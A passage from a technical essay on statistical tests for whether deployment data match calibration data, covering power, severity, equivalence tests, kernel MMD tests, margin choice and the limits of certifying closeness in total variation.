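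Following Cohen's rule is much better than ignoring power, but Hoenig and Heisey (2001) point out in *The Abuse of Power* that it discards most of the information in the data. In the test with 393 cases a side, equal sample averages are about 51 times as likely under no shift as under a rise of 0.2. If the deployment average is 0.136 higher, the test still doesn't reject (p = 0.057), but that difference is about 4 times as likely under the rise as under no shift, because 0.136 is closer to 0.2 than to zero. The ratio of 4.75 is correct for someone who knows only that the deployment passed. A developer who has the samples also knows the observed difference, and should report it.

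Hoenig and Heisey also show that, as samples grow, requiring both high power and a non-significant result can reject the case with better evidence of closeness. Suppose one developer has 100 cases a side and observes a rise of 0.25, while another has 10,000 a side and observes a rise of 0.03. The first deployment passes, although the 95% confidence interval for its shift runs from −0.03 to 0.53. The second fails, despite far better evidence of closeness. Its interval runs from 0.002 to 0.058, which excludes 0.107, the shift that would raise the failure rate to 12%. Hoenig and Heisey recommend looking at the confidence interval, or reversing the hypotheses so that the developer has to reject a large difference.

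### Power computed from the result

Many researchers make the worse mistake of calculating *observed power*, which is power computed after the test by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and at least two journals had policies asking for them.

Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because the p-value determines it. In a z-test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. A developer using this test therefore can't report high observed power when the test fails to reject.

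Observed power also ranks results in the wrong order. Suppose two developers each test 100 cases per sample and get p-values of 0.90 and 0.06. Their observed powers are about 5% and 47%. If high power plus non-rejection supported equality, the second developer would have the better case, even though their samples differ far more. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

The objection to observed power does not apply to every power calculation made after the data are in, although it is sometimes read that way. A test's power against a fixed shift is the same whether the developer calculates it before the test or a year later. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that researchers wrongly treat planned power as always desirable and post-hoc power as always suspect, and it cites earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed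 power to all post-hoc calculations. The shift must come from the coverage claim, however, and not from the sample. A developer who picks the shift after the test can still pick one large enough to make the power look good.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos keep Neyman's idea but apply it to the result actually observed. They say a claim passes a *severe* test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that fit it less well if it were false. For the claim "scores have risen by less than 0.2", severity is the probability of observing a larger rise than the developer did, if the true rise were 0.2.

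With 100 cases a side, severity is 92% if the observed rise is zero, 76% if it is 0.1, and 36% if it is 0.25. None of these results is significant and the power is 29% in each case, so power alone can't distinguish them. Severity can also be used to find which claim the data support. After an observed rise of 0.1, the claim that scores have risen by less than 0.33 reaches 95% severity, and it allows a failure rate of up to about 17%. This 0.33 limit is the same as a one-sided 95% confidence bound. It is useful for a developer to report, though much less reassuring than "no significant difference".

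*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* disputes the common description of severity as power with a moving cutoff, and shows that severity doesn't stabilize as the sample grows unless the threshold for calling a test severe depends on the sample size. This is a problem for using severity as a general rule for accepting hypotheses, but a developer can still use severity to say how large a shift one sample doesn't rule out.

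### Prior plausibility

Tijmstra objects that neither power nor severity measures how probable the assumption is. Suppose someone accepts "no shift" whenever a test with 90% power doesn't reject. If the prior probability of no shift is 50%, about 10% of these acceptances are wrong. With a prior of 10%, about 49% are wrong, and with a prior of 1%, about 91% are.

The prior probability that deployment matches calibration is often low. A company that launches its support chatbot in a new country should expect different questions, so a test that finds no difference should reassure it less than it would a company that only added more customers of the same kind. The prior also affects the power, because a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect has to average the power over the plausible shifts, weighted by how likely each is.

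In one of Tijmstra's examples, a researcher wants to compare boys' and girls' response times with a test that assumes equal variances. She first tests whether the variances differ, finds no significant difference (p = 0.060), and proceeds. The main test gives a significant difference in response times (p = 0.044), but a version that doesn't assume equal variances gives p = 0.095. A Bayesian analysis finds the data almost equally likely under equal and unequal variances, with a ratio of 1.07. Passing the variance test therefore gave her essentially no evidence for the assumption her finding depends on.

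Mayo's approach avoids priors because people disagree about them, and that disagreement is a real drawback of Tijmstra's approach. But anyone who decides which deployments may rely on a guarantee will want to know how many of the accepted claims are false, and they can't work that out from the properties of the test alone.

### Using the test as a gate

Suppose a company lets a deployment go ahead under its guarantee only if the deployment passes a z-test. The company compares 100 cases drawn from a large calibration set with 100 deployment cases, and the deployment passes if the test doesn't reject. Half of the company's deployments have no shift and 90% coverage, and the other half have the running case's shift and 86.0% coverage. Without the test, average coverage is 88.0%.

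The gate stops 5% of the unshifted deployments and 29% of the shifted ones, which is 17% of the company's deployments overall. Of those that pass, 57% are unshifted, so average coverage is about 88.3%, 0.3 points higher than without the gate.

| Cases per side | Unshifted share of passing deployments | Their average coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 50% | 88.0% |
| 100 | 57% | 88.3% |
| 393 | 83% | 89.3% |
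| 1,000 | 99% | 90.0% |

The gate raises average coverage only by reducing the share of shifted deployments among those that pass. A shifted deployment that passes still has coverage of 86.0%. If nine deployments in ten are shifted, a gate with 100 cases in each sample raises average coverage only from 86.4% to 86.5%.

Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, review the long-running research on testing an assumption and then relying on it. They argue for evaluating the whole procedure, including what the analyst does after a rejection. In one of their simulations, an analyst first tests for normality, then compares two groups with a t-test if normality isn't rejected and a rank test if it is. When the data came from an exponential distribution, the preliminary test usually rejected normality, correctly. But the rank test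 then missed a real difference 49% of the time, while the t-test would have missed it 34% of the time. With a mildly skewed distribution, the two-step procedure missed fewer differences than either test alone, but produced slightly too many false alarms.

In the exponential case, the preliminary test correctly rejected normality, but the analyst needed to know which test would work better, and normality was a poor guide to that. Similarly, an equality test can correctly detect a harmless shift and lead a developer to abandon a guarantee that still holds.

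### Pre-trend tests in economics

Economists have had a similar argument about *difference-in-differences* studies. To estimate what a new policy did, an economist compares the change in an outcome where the policy applied with the change where it didn't. This works if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so economists test whether the trends were parallel before the policy and proceed if they find no significant difference.

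Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, calculated what the tests in 12 papers from three leading economics journals could have missed. None of the papers discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out. Roth found that a trend the test would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the paper's estimated effect. In the most extreme case, a trend the test would detect half the time produced a bias larger than the estimated effect, and the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time.

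He also found that estimates of a policy's effect can be more biased among datasets that pass the test than among all datasets. Datasets that pass are a selected group, in which chance has hidden part of the trend. The same chance errors affect the estimate, and in most of the 12 papers they increased its bias. For the first period after the policy, the bias among passing datasets could be about twice the bias overall.

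In the running case, too, among shifted deployments that pass with 100 cases a side, the observed rise in scores averages 0.13, although the true rise is 0.2. If the developer then estimates the deployment failure rate from the same 100 cases, the estimate averages about 13.2% instead of 14.0%. Selecting deployments that pass can also help. A shifted deployment is more likely to pass when the calibration scores in the test happen to be high. If the developer also sets the threshold from those 100 calibration cases, the threshold is then higher too, which adds about 0.8 points to coverage.

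Christian Hennig calls the general problem the "goodness-of-fit paradox". When data are used only if they pass a test of a model, the model usually no longer holds exactly for them. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), he grants Mayo's reply that this selection is harmless if the check is independent of the main question, but says that they are rarely exactly independent. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (2026) proposes making the estimate independent of the check, at least in large samples, by subtracting the part of the estimate that varies with the check. A developer with enough data can more simply test on one sample and estimate from another. Neither method removes the harm from a shift that the test missed.

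Screening can still be useful in Roth's model. As in the example of the gate, a test helps by removing biased studies but may hurt by distorting those that remain. It helps least when nearly all studies are biased or the test has little power.

*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) states the assumption that would justify a preliminary test: if the violation of parallel trends before the policy is below a level fixed in advance, the violation afterwards is no worse than the one before. Given that assumption, the paper's confidence intervals are valid in large samples for studies that pass the test. They are wider than usual because they allow for the estimated violation and the uncertainty in it. In data on a reform of local government in Vietnam, two outcomes passed. The third, whether a district had an agricultural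 centre, failed, and the paper reports no effect estimate for it.

A developer could copy this by subtracting the estimated shift and its uncertainty from the claimed coverage, instead of treating a pass as proof that the shift is zero. The developer would also have to defend an assumption like theirs, such as that later months will differ from calibration no more than the pilot did. Other economists use equivalence tests, as in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023).

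### Balance tests

When researchers can't assign a treatment at random, they often use *matching*, which discards cases until the treated and untreated groups look alike. Many run a t-test on each background variable and stop discarding cases once no difference is significant.

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings about Causal Inference*, showed why a non-significant test is poor evidence that two groups match. They used data from a programme to reduce school dropout, with 428 students from a treated school and 434 from a control school, and discarded control students at random, which can't improve the match on average. The t-statistic for the difference in earlier mathematics scores still fell from a highly significant 3.7 to a non-significant 1.6, while the difference in average scores stayed the same. The p-value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also rose steadily as they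 discarded more students.

They recommend measures of balance that don't depend on sample size, such as the difference in means. They also argue that hypothesis tests are irrelevant here, because balance is a property of the students in the study and not of some larger population. The recommendation applies fully to deployment, but the argument about populations does not. A coverage claim is about future cases, so a developer has to account for sampling error, and a small observed difference between two small samples is not enough to show a match either.

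### Making a test easy to pass

The 5% significance level limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, which protects readers in most research because the scientist wants to reject. Here the developer wants the test to find no difference, and the 5% level doesn't limit how often it misses a real one. Tijmstra similarly argues that when researchers test an assumption, missing a violation usually does more harm than a false alarm, yet standard practice controls only false alarms.

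The simplest way to pass the test is to use less data. In the running example, a developer who keeps a random 100 of the 1,000 cases in each sample raises the chance of passing from less than 1% to 71%.

Another way is to test features that the shift doesn't affect, such as ticket lengths after a change in the refund rules. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Adding irrelevant features to a joint test has a similar but milder effect. In the previous section's example, adding 99 of them reduced a kernel test's power from 80% to 14%, which lowers the ratio from 4.75 to 1.1.

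The developer can also repeat a failed test. With 393 cases a side, a shifted deployment passes 20% of the time, but with up to five attempts on fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once is 67%. An unshifted deployment is almost certain to pass at least once, so a report that mentions only the successful attempt is evidence for no shift with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1. This can happen without dishonesty. People naturally look for a problem with the sample after a rejection, find one, and repeat the test, but few look for a problem after a pass.

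Some choices that are normally considered rigorous also make the test easier to pass. With 393 cases in each sample, lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% reduces the ratio for a pass from 4.75 to 2.4, while raising it to 20% increases the ratio to about 12. A Bonferroni correction over 20 features, when only one has shifted, brings the ratio below 2. Lowering the level and applying the correction both protect against false alarms, which the developer already has strong reason to avoid.

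### What pre-registration fixes

A developer can *pre-register* the test by recording the plan with a third party before collecting the deployment data. Shamsudheen and Hennig suggest defining the whole procedure in advance when testing assumptions, and they cite clinical trial guidelines that ask researchers to specify both the tests and what they will do after a rejection. They also cite psychologists who advise against committing to a mechanical decision tree. An informal look at the data can reveal problems that no planned test would have caught. A developer can pre-register a test and also look at the data informally, provided the report separates the planned test from any later analysis.

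Pre-registration works well against repeated attempts and features chosen after the fact. Readers can't detect either from the published result, so a record made beforehand is almost their only protection. The record has to specify how many attempts are allowed and what happens after a rejection. If the team commits only to "investigate and retest", it can make as many attempts as it likes.

Pre-registration doesn't stop a developer from openly choosing a weak test. A company could pre-register a comparison of 20 calibration cases with 20 deployment cases, run it once and report it in full. A deployment with the running case's shift would pass about 90% of the time, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.05. To prevent this, the plan also has to name the shift that would matter for the coverage claim and state the test's power to detect it.

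## Equivalence tests, which presume a difference

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses of an equality test. Its null hypothesis is that the calibration and deployment distributions differ by at least a stated margin, and rejecting it is evidence that they are closer than that. A developer with too little data can't reject the null hypothesis, and so gets no evidence from the test that the distributions are close. The 5% significance level now limits how often a developer wrongly declares two distributions close, which is the error that matters for a coverage claim.

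### Two one-sided tests

The simplest equivalence test compares two averages. Schuirmann (1987) studied it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* as a way to show that two formulations of a drug deliver the same average amount to the bloodstream. The test has four steps when applied to scores.

1. Before collecting deployment data, choose a margin Δ for the change in the average score.
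2. Test the hypothesis that the average has risen by Δ or more. At the 5% level, reject it if the observed change is more than 1.645 standard errors below Δ.
3. Test the hypothesis that the average has fallen by Δ or more in the same way.
4. Conclude that the change is smaller than Δ only if both tests reject.

The developer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If the average has risen by Δ or more, the developer can claim equivalence only by wrongly rejecting the hypothesis in step 2, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a fall of Δ or more. The procedure gives the same answer as computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that all of it lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because it must leave out 5% at each end.

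In the running case, a margin of 0.107 is the rise in scores that brings the failure rate from 10% to 12%. In the previous section, a deployment with 100 cases a side and an observed rise of 0.25 passed the equality test. Its 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.48, which extends past the margin, so it fails the equivalence test. The deployment with 10,000 cases a side and an observed rise of 0.03 failed the equality test, but it passes the equivalence test because its interval, from 0.007 to 0.053, is inside the margin.

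Small samples can't pass at all. With 100 cases a side, the interval extends 0.23 in each direction, so even identical sample averages wouldn't establish a margin of 0.2. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of cases needed, which for samples of equal size is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/(Δ − |δ|)²

where δ is the true change in standard deviations and z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, or 1.28 if δ is zero, because chance can then push the result out of bounds on either side.

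| Margin | Failure rate at the margin | Fewest cases per side that could pass | 80% power, no true shift | 80% power, true rise of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 14% | 136 | about 430 | about 550 |
| 0.107 | 12% | about 480 | about 1,500 | about 3,900 |

The figures for no true shift are only slightly higher than the 393 and 1,400 cases that an equality test needs to detect shifts of the same sizes. The two tests differ mainly when a developer has less data. If scores have risen by 0.2, an equality test with 100 cases a side passes the deployment 71% of the time. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 passes it at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

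Only a rise in scores harms coverage. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, notes that a researcher can drop one of the two bounds. If nothing has shifted, a developer who tests only whether scores have risen by Δ or more needs about 310 cases a side for a margin of 0.2 and about 1,090 for 0.107.

When Schuirmann wrote, drug researchers usually relied on what he called the power approach. They declared two products equivalent if an equality test didn't reject and its estimated power to detect a difference as large as the margin was at least 80%. He calculated that the risk of a false claim of equivalence could reach 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom (about 12 subjects) and 12% with 100 degrees of freedom, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. Many had believed it was held at 5%. But in a very precise study, researchers using the power approach would almost never have declared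 equivalence if the true difference was 60% of the margin, even though that difference is acceptable. The two one-sided tests kept the risk of a false claim at or below 5% in all these cases.

Equivalence tests have low power in small studies, and a test that avoids this problem can lead to a conclusion of equivalence that the data don't support. Schuirmann discusses a rival procedure whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If these are 0.44 and 0.40, both are far too high to rule out a large difference in either direction, but the rival procedure's p-value is 0.04, low enough to conclude equivalence.

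Like the z-test, the two one-sided tests compare only averages. If the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to 1.2 and the average stays the same, the failure rate rises to 14.3%, but a large enough sample will still pass almost every time. When labels are available, counting failures directly is a better test because it assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. With about 1,550 labelled deployment cases, it has an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate is below 12% if the true rate is 10%. Without labels, the developer has to compare inputs or features, which may shift without changing any single average.

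### Kernel tests of equivalence

Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions. Their null hypothesis is that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two distributions is at least θ, and they propose two ways to test it.

One version uses a normal approximation, since the estimate of the squared MMD is roughly normal in large samples if the two distributions differ. The analyst subtracts θ² from the estimate, divides by an estimated standard error, and declares equivalence if the result is below −1.645. This works poorly for small margins. The estimate has a skewed distribution when the true MMD is zero, so the normal approximation is poor when the true MMD is close to zero. The usual estimate of the standard error can also be too small. Both problems lead to too many false claims of equivalence.

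The other version avoids the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality. The MMD is a distance, so

true MMD ≤ MMD between the samples + error of the calibration sample + error of the deployment sample

where the error of a sample is its distance from the distribution that produced it. The analyst can't observe these errors but can estimate how large they tend to be with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the old ones:

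1. Compute the MMD between the two samples.
2. Draw a new calibration sample of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and compute the MMD between the new sample and the old one. Do the same for the deployment sample, and add the two values.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums.
4. Declare equivalence if the MMD from step 1 plus this percentile is less than θ.

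The method is cautious because it allows for both errors hiding as much of the difference as they can, which rarely happens.

Liu and Gandy first compared the approaches on normal distributions with different means, using samples of 200. Each test compared one sample with a known distribution using the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of the MMD. They set the margin to match a difference in means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6. The normal version had more power at every margin, but it declared equivalence too often when the true difference was close to the margin, especially for the smaller margins. The bootstrap version controlled this error better.

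They tested the MMD versions on MNIST digits, comparing images of ones with a mixture of ones and threes. The normal version again produced too many false findings of equivalence. The bootstrap version controlled its error rate and detected equivalence nearly every time when the mixture contained no threes. Its power was high partly because they had chosen a margin large enough for the sample to pass easily.

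In the running case, the bootstrap version needs nearly three times as much data as the two one-sided tests. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a rise of 0.2 corresponds to an MMD of 0.088. To show that the MMD is below that margin with 80% power when nothing has shifted, a developer needs roughly 1,200 cases a side, compared with 430 for the two one-sided tests. For the margin that corresponds to a rise of 0.107, the developer needs roughly 4,200 instead of 1,500. The bootstrap version does cover changes in spread and shape as well as in the average. But a small MMD doesn't by itself bound the loss of coverage, so a developer who passes this test still needs an argument that connects the MMD to failures.

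A permutation test can't supply the threshold for either version. Shuffling cases between the samples gives both groups the same mixture of calibration and deployment cases, so the shuffled values show how large the MMD gets by chance when the true distance is zero. The threshold for an equivalence test depends instead on how small the MMD gets by chance when the true distance is θ.

### Tests with the tolerance in the null

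Not every test called an "equivalence test" takes a difference as its null hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), on whether small parts of a language model account for its behavior, uses the name for a test whose null hypothesis is that a probability lies within a tolerance ε of one half. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not establish equivalence in the sense used here.

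Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, propose a kernel test of the same form for comparing datasets, which they call distribution closeness testing.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality test | The distance is zero | The distributions differ |
| Closeness test | The distance is at most ε | The distributions differ by more than ε |
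| Equivalence test | The distance is at least θ | The distributions differ by less than θ |

Their distance is the squared MMD divided by a quantity that shrinks as the two distributions become more concentrated, so two tight clusters count as farther apart than two diffuse ones with the same MMD. They chose this scaling because, in a simulation, among pairs with equal MMDs, the more concentrated ones were easier to tell apart. The test rejects if the estimated distance exceeds ε by more than 1.645 standard errors.

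This test can't use a permutation threshold either. Suppose the developer tolerates a rise of 0.107 in the average score, the true rise is 0.1, and each sample has 10,000 cases. After shuffling, the two averages rarely differ by more than 0.028, so a permutation test would reject almost every time, even though the shift is within the tolerance.

Zhou and colleagues write that a failure to reject should be read as "within tolerance". A small sample can also cause a failure to reject, so this reading has the same weakness as taking a nonsignificant equality test to mean "identical". With a tolerance of 0.107 and 100 cases a side, a deployment whose scores have risen by 0.2, almost twice the tolerance, still passes a one-sided test 84% of the time. It passes an equality test on the same data 71% of the time, so adding a tolerance makes the problem worse. A pass is only about 1.2 times as likely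 with no shift as with a rise of 0.2.

The test is useful for raising alarms and for deciding whether to retrain a model. Unlike an equality test, it does not flag trivial differences in large logs, and a rejection is evidence of a shift larger than the developer will tolerate.

The paper's case studies fit this use. In one, Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by how much a classifier's average confidence changed on a newer version of the dataset. They divided the classes into ten groups and used the distance for one middle group as the tolerance. With samples of 150 images, the test rejected about 5% of the time for groups with the same or a smaller change in confidence, and more often for groups with a larger one. A second study used CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes and set the tolerance at a change of 4/255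 in pixel values. The test again rejected more often for larger changes. In both cases, the developer needs no labels for the new data. But harm increases with distance for these shifts, and a developer can't assume that for an unknown shift.

### What follows after a test of equivalence

A clinical trial may have few patients in its control group, while earlier trials have many who received the same control treatment. In *test-then-pool*, researchers test whether the historical and current controls differ, pool them if the test finds no difference, and compare the pooled group with the treated patients. This is the same procedure as the deployment gate in the previous section and has the same flaw. When the current control group is small, the equality test has little power, so researchers can pool groups that differ and then find treatment effects that don't exist.

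Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, pool historical and current controls only if Liu and Gandy's bootstrap test establishes that the two groups are within a margin. They also correct the final comparison, because groups within the margin can still differ, and an ordinary permutation test would assume they don't. Their *partial permutation* shuffles only the current controls and the treated patients, who have the same distribution if the treatment has no effect, and leaves the historical patients where they are. Their *partial bootstrap* resamples the historical patients separately and draws both an artificial control group and an artificial treated group from the current controls.

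In simulations with 100 treated patients, 50 current controls and 100 historical ones, ordinary test-then-pool found false effects too often. The new procedure kept the false-effect rate near the 5% level and had more power than a trial that ignored the historical data, but its error control was only approximate. In one set of simulations, the historical average was 0.2 standard deviations above the current one and the treatment had no effect. With the default kernel width, the procedure pooled the groups 31% of the time and found a false effect 6.4% of the time with the partial bootstrap and 5.1% with partial permutation. With a wider kernel and the same margin, it pooled the groups 81% of the time, and those error rates rose to 7.4% and 6.5%.

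Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. They repeatedly sampled 200 villages in the programme and 50 outside it, and used the previous year's enrolment in those 50 villages as historical controls. The procedure detected the programme's effect in 61% of samples, compared with 40% without the historical data. This case was favourable because the procedure pooled the data 99.4% of the time, so the equivalence test rarely had to exclude the historical data. The historical and current figures also came from the same villages, while the theory assumes independent samples.

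A developer can adopt the correction as well as the test. After establishing that scores have risen by less than 0.107, the developer can claim 88% coverage, or raise the threshold from 1.28 to 1.39 and keep claiming 90%. Claiming 90% at the old threshold would repeat the error of ordinary test-then-pool, because it treats a shift within the margin as no shift. Both corrected claims assume that the shift moves all scores by the same amount.

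### Choosing the margin

The most defensible margin comes from the coverage claim. The developer decides how much loss of coverage the use can tolerate and converts that loss to a distance. A loss of two percentage points gives a margin of 0.107 for the average score if the shape of the distribution stays the same, or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.02 with no assumption about shape. Converting the loss to an MMD requires further assumptions. The next section covers which distances a test can certify.

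This is a practical problem for kernel tests, because the size of an MMD is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues used a margin of 0.4 in their simulations. For normal distributions and a kernel of width 1, that corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.95 standard deviations, which would raise the failure rate in the running case from 10% to 37%. Such a margin may be acceptable in their setting, since they correct the final comparison for the remaining difference, but it is too wide to support a coverage claim. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that their margins need a more intuitive interpretation, like the one that explicit biological criteria provide in drug studies.

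Zhou and colleagues suggest using a reference pair, two datasets known to be close enough. If a model trained on ImageNet also works well on another set of photographs, the distance between the two sets becomes the margin for new data. Without a suitable pair, a developer can add noise to the calibration data and use the largest amount that still seems negligible. This ties the margin to observed performance, but a distance doesn't record the direction of a shift. A fall in scores raises coverage and an equal rise lowers it, so a developer whose reference pair happened to involve a fall would also tolerate an equal rise. The method also treats the reference distance as exactly known, which is reasonable only if the reference datasets are large.

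Liu and Gandy propose setting the margin θ according to what the sample can detect. The analyst picks a power, such as 80%, and makes θ just large enough to guarantee that the bootstrap test passes identical distributions that often. The drawback is that the standard becomes looser when a developer collects less data. The running case, again with a kernel of width 1, shows how loose it becomes.

| Cases per side | Margin (MMD), approximate | Equivalent rise in scores | Failure rate at the margin |
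| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 11% |

With 200 cases a side, a developer could announce that deployment is equivalent to calibration even though the failure rate has more than doubled. The objection is right that this margin is a poor standard of acceptability, but it doesn't show that the test is invalid. The margin depends on the sample sizes and on how much the data vary, but not on the observed distance between the samples, so in large samples a claim that the MMD is below 0.24 still has roughly the stated error rate. That claim is too weak to support 90% coverage. When planning, a developer with a fixed budget can use the calculation to check whether the data could ever support the margin that the coverage claim requires.

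Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, test whether medical prediction models work equally well for two groups of patients. They show how to calculate the equivalence margin that a fixed sample can support, but say that researchers should normally set the margin first and then choose the sample size.

Choosing the margin after seeing the result is much worse, because any deployment can then pass. The developer who observed a rise of 0.25 with 100 cases a side could pass by declaring a margin of 0.49, just above the upper end of the 90% interval. Yang and colleagues warn that adjusting the margin afterwards may break the error guarantee.

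How strict a margin is depends on how it is expressed as well as on its size. Watson and colleagues allow the ratio between the two groups' results to lie anywhere from 0.80 to 1.25, a range adapted from a rule of thumb in US employment law. Applied to coverage, this range would let 90% fall to 72%, but applied to the failure rate, it would let 10% rise only to 12.5%. The choice also affects how much data is needed. In their standard example, a model detects 75% of patients with a disease and misses 25%. Showing equivalence takes about 1,200 patients for the detection rate and about 11,100 for the miss rate. A developer could therefore make a test much easier to pass by stating the margin as a percentage of coverage instead of a percentage of failures. Stating it in percentage points avoids this, since a loss of two points of coverage is also a gain of two points in failures.

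### Are margins arbitrary?

Critics of equivalence tests can fairly ask why 12% should be acceptable and 13% not. The data can't determine where to set the margin. *baymedr*, a paper on software for Bayesian versions of these tests, states that specifying the margin "is not a statistical question" and leaves it to experts in the field or to regulators. Schuirmann leaves it to specialists in medicine and drug formulation. Watson and colleagues call it an ethical and clinical decision, and defend their own range only as a way to compare results with earlier work.

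A developer who relies on an equality test also in effect accepts a margin, without stating or justifying it. With 100 cases a side, the smallest rise in scores that the test detects 80% of the time is about 0.40, which corresponds to a failure rate of 19%. The amount of available data determines this margin, which makes it more arbitrary than one based on a judgment about how many failures users can tolerate.

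A coverage claim already contains a similar judgment. Someone decided that a 10% failure rate was tolerable, and whoever could defend that number should be able to say whether 12% is tolerable too. If it isn't, the developer has to calibrate to a lower failure rate at the start to leave room for some shift.

Readers who disagree with the margin can still use the result if the developer reports the confidence interval. Watson and colleagues recommend emphasizing the estimate and its interval over the yes-or-no conclusion. In the example with 10,000 cases a side, the interval for the rise in scores ended at 0.053. A reader who would accept a failure rate of 11% but not 12% needs a rise of less than 0.055, which the data also support.

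## Which claims of closeness can be certified

An equivalence test needs a distance that samples can bound from above. The total variation distance between whole cases limits the loss of coverage, but without further assumptions, samples can bound it only from below. A developer can therefore show that deployment differs from calibration by at least some amount, but not that it differs by at most some amount.

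### A distance of 1 that no sample reveals

Suppose calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Deployment inputs are drawn uniformly from a fixed set of M numbers, which were themselves drawn at random from the same interval. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum, because the set has probability 1 in deployment and 0 in calibration. But a developer with n deployment cases can't detect the difference if M is far larger than n².

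1. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of deployment cases, and each pair coincides with probability 1/M. The chance of any repeat is therefore less than n²/(2M).
2. Without repeats, the sample consists of n different numbers that were themselves random draws from the interval. It has the same distribution as n fresh calibration inputs.
3. So any procedure declares this deployment close to calibration almost as often as it would declare an identical one close. Averaged over the choice of the M numbers, the two probabilities differ by less than n²/(2M).
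4. Suppose the procedure wrongly certifies closeness at most 5% of the time, whatever the distributions are. It then certifies identical distributions at most 5% + n²/(2M) of the time. This holds for every M, so the limit is 5%.

With 1,000 cases and a billion points, n²/(2M) is 0.0005. The argument holds for every margin below 1 and any calibration distribution in which no single value has positive probability, even if the developer knows that distribution exactly. An equivalence test for total variation that controls its error rate is therefore useless here, since it passes a perfect match no more than 5% of the time.

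In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give a version of this example with M equal to the square of the sample size. A large sample then has no repeats about 61% of the time (their figure of 63% is slightly too high). They conclude that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ.

Estimating the distributions first doesn't help certify closeness in total variation. Devroye and Györfi (2002) prove in *Distribution and Density Estimation* that for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution for which the total variation error stays above 1/4 at every sample size. By contrast, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error of the empirical distribution shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for every distribution.

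### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that many properties of an unknown distribution have this asymmetry. An analyst can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because other peaks may be too narrow for the sample to reveal.

In his method, the analyst considers all the distributions compatible with the sample at the chosen confidence level, such as those within a certain Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of it, and reports the smallest value of the property among them. For total variation, the smallest value can be informative, but the largest is always 1, because some distribution on finitely many points lies within the permitted Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, however small that distance is.

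A trained classifier gives a practical lower bound. Any rule that sorts cases into "calibration" and "deployment" defines an event, and the total variation distance is at least the difference between that event's probabilities under the two distributions. In Michel and Näf (2020), *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, this becomes

TV ≥ (share of calibration cases sorted correctly) + (share of deployment cases sorted correctly) − 1

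To allow for sampling error, the developer subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. In the earlier example, 60% accuracy gave an estimate of 0.20. With 1,000 held-out cases from each side, the 95% lower bound is about 0.16. The bound is valid in large samples even if the classifier is poor.

The result also depends on the cutoff above which the classifier labels a case "deployment". In one of Michel and Näf's simulations, 1% of deployment cases came from a shifted distribution, and each sample had 10,000 cases. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, a random forest labelled about half of each sample "deployment", and the p-value was 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, it gave that label to 75 deployment cases and only 13 calibration cases, and the p-value was 0.0009. If the developer had fixed that cutoff in advance, the lower bound on the distance would be about 0.005, roughly half the true value.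 Michel and Näf also propose an estimator that searches all cutoffs and corrects for the search.

### Does smoothness rule these cases out?

The example with M random points is artificial, and its shift is harmless. If the system fails on 10% of calibration inputs, it will fail on very nearly 10% of a billion inputs drawn from the same distribution. But a small change to the example makes the shift harmful.

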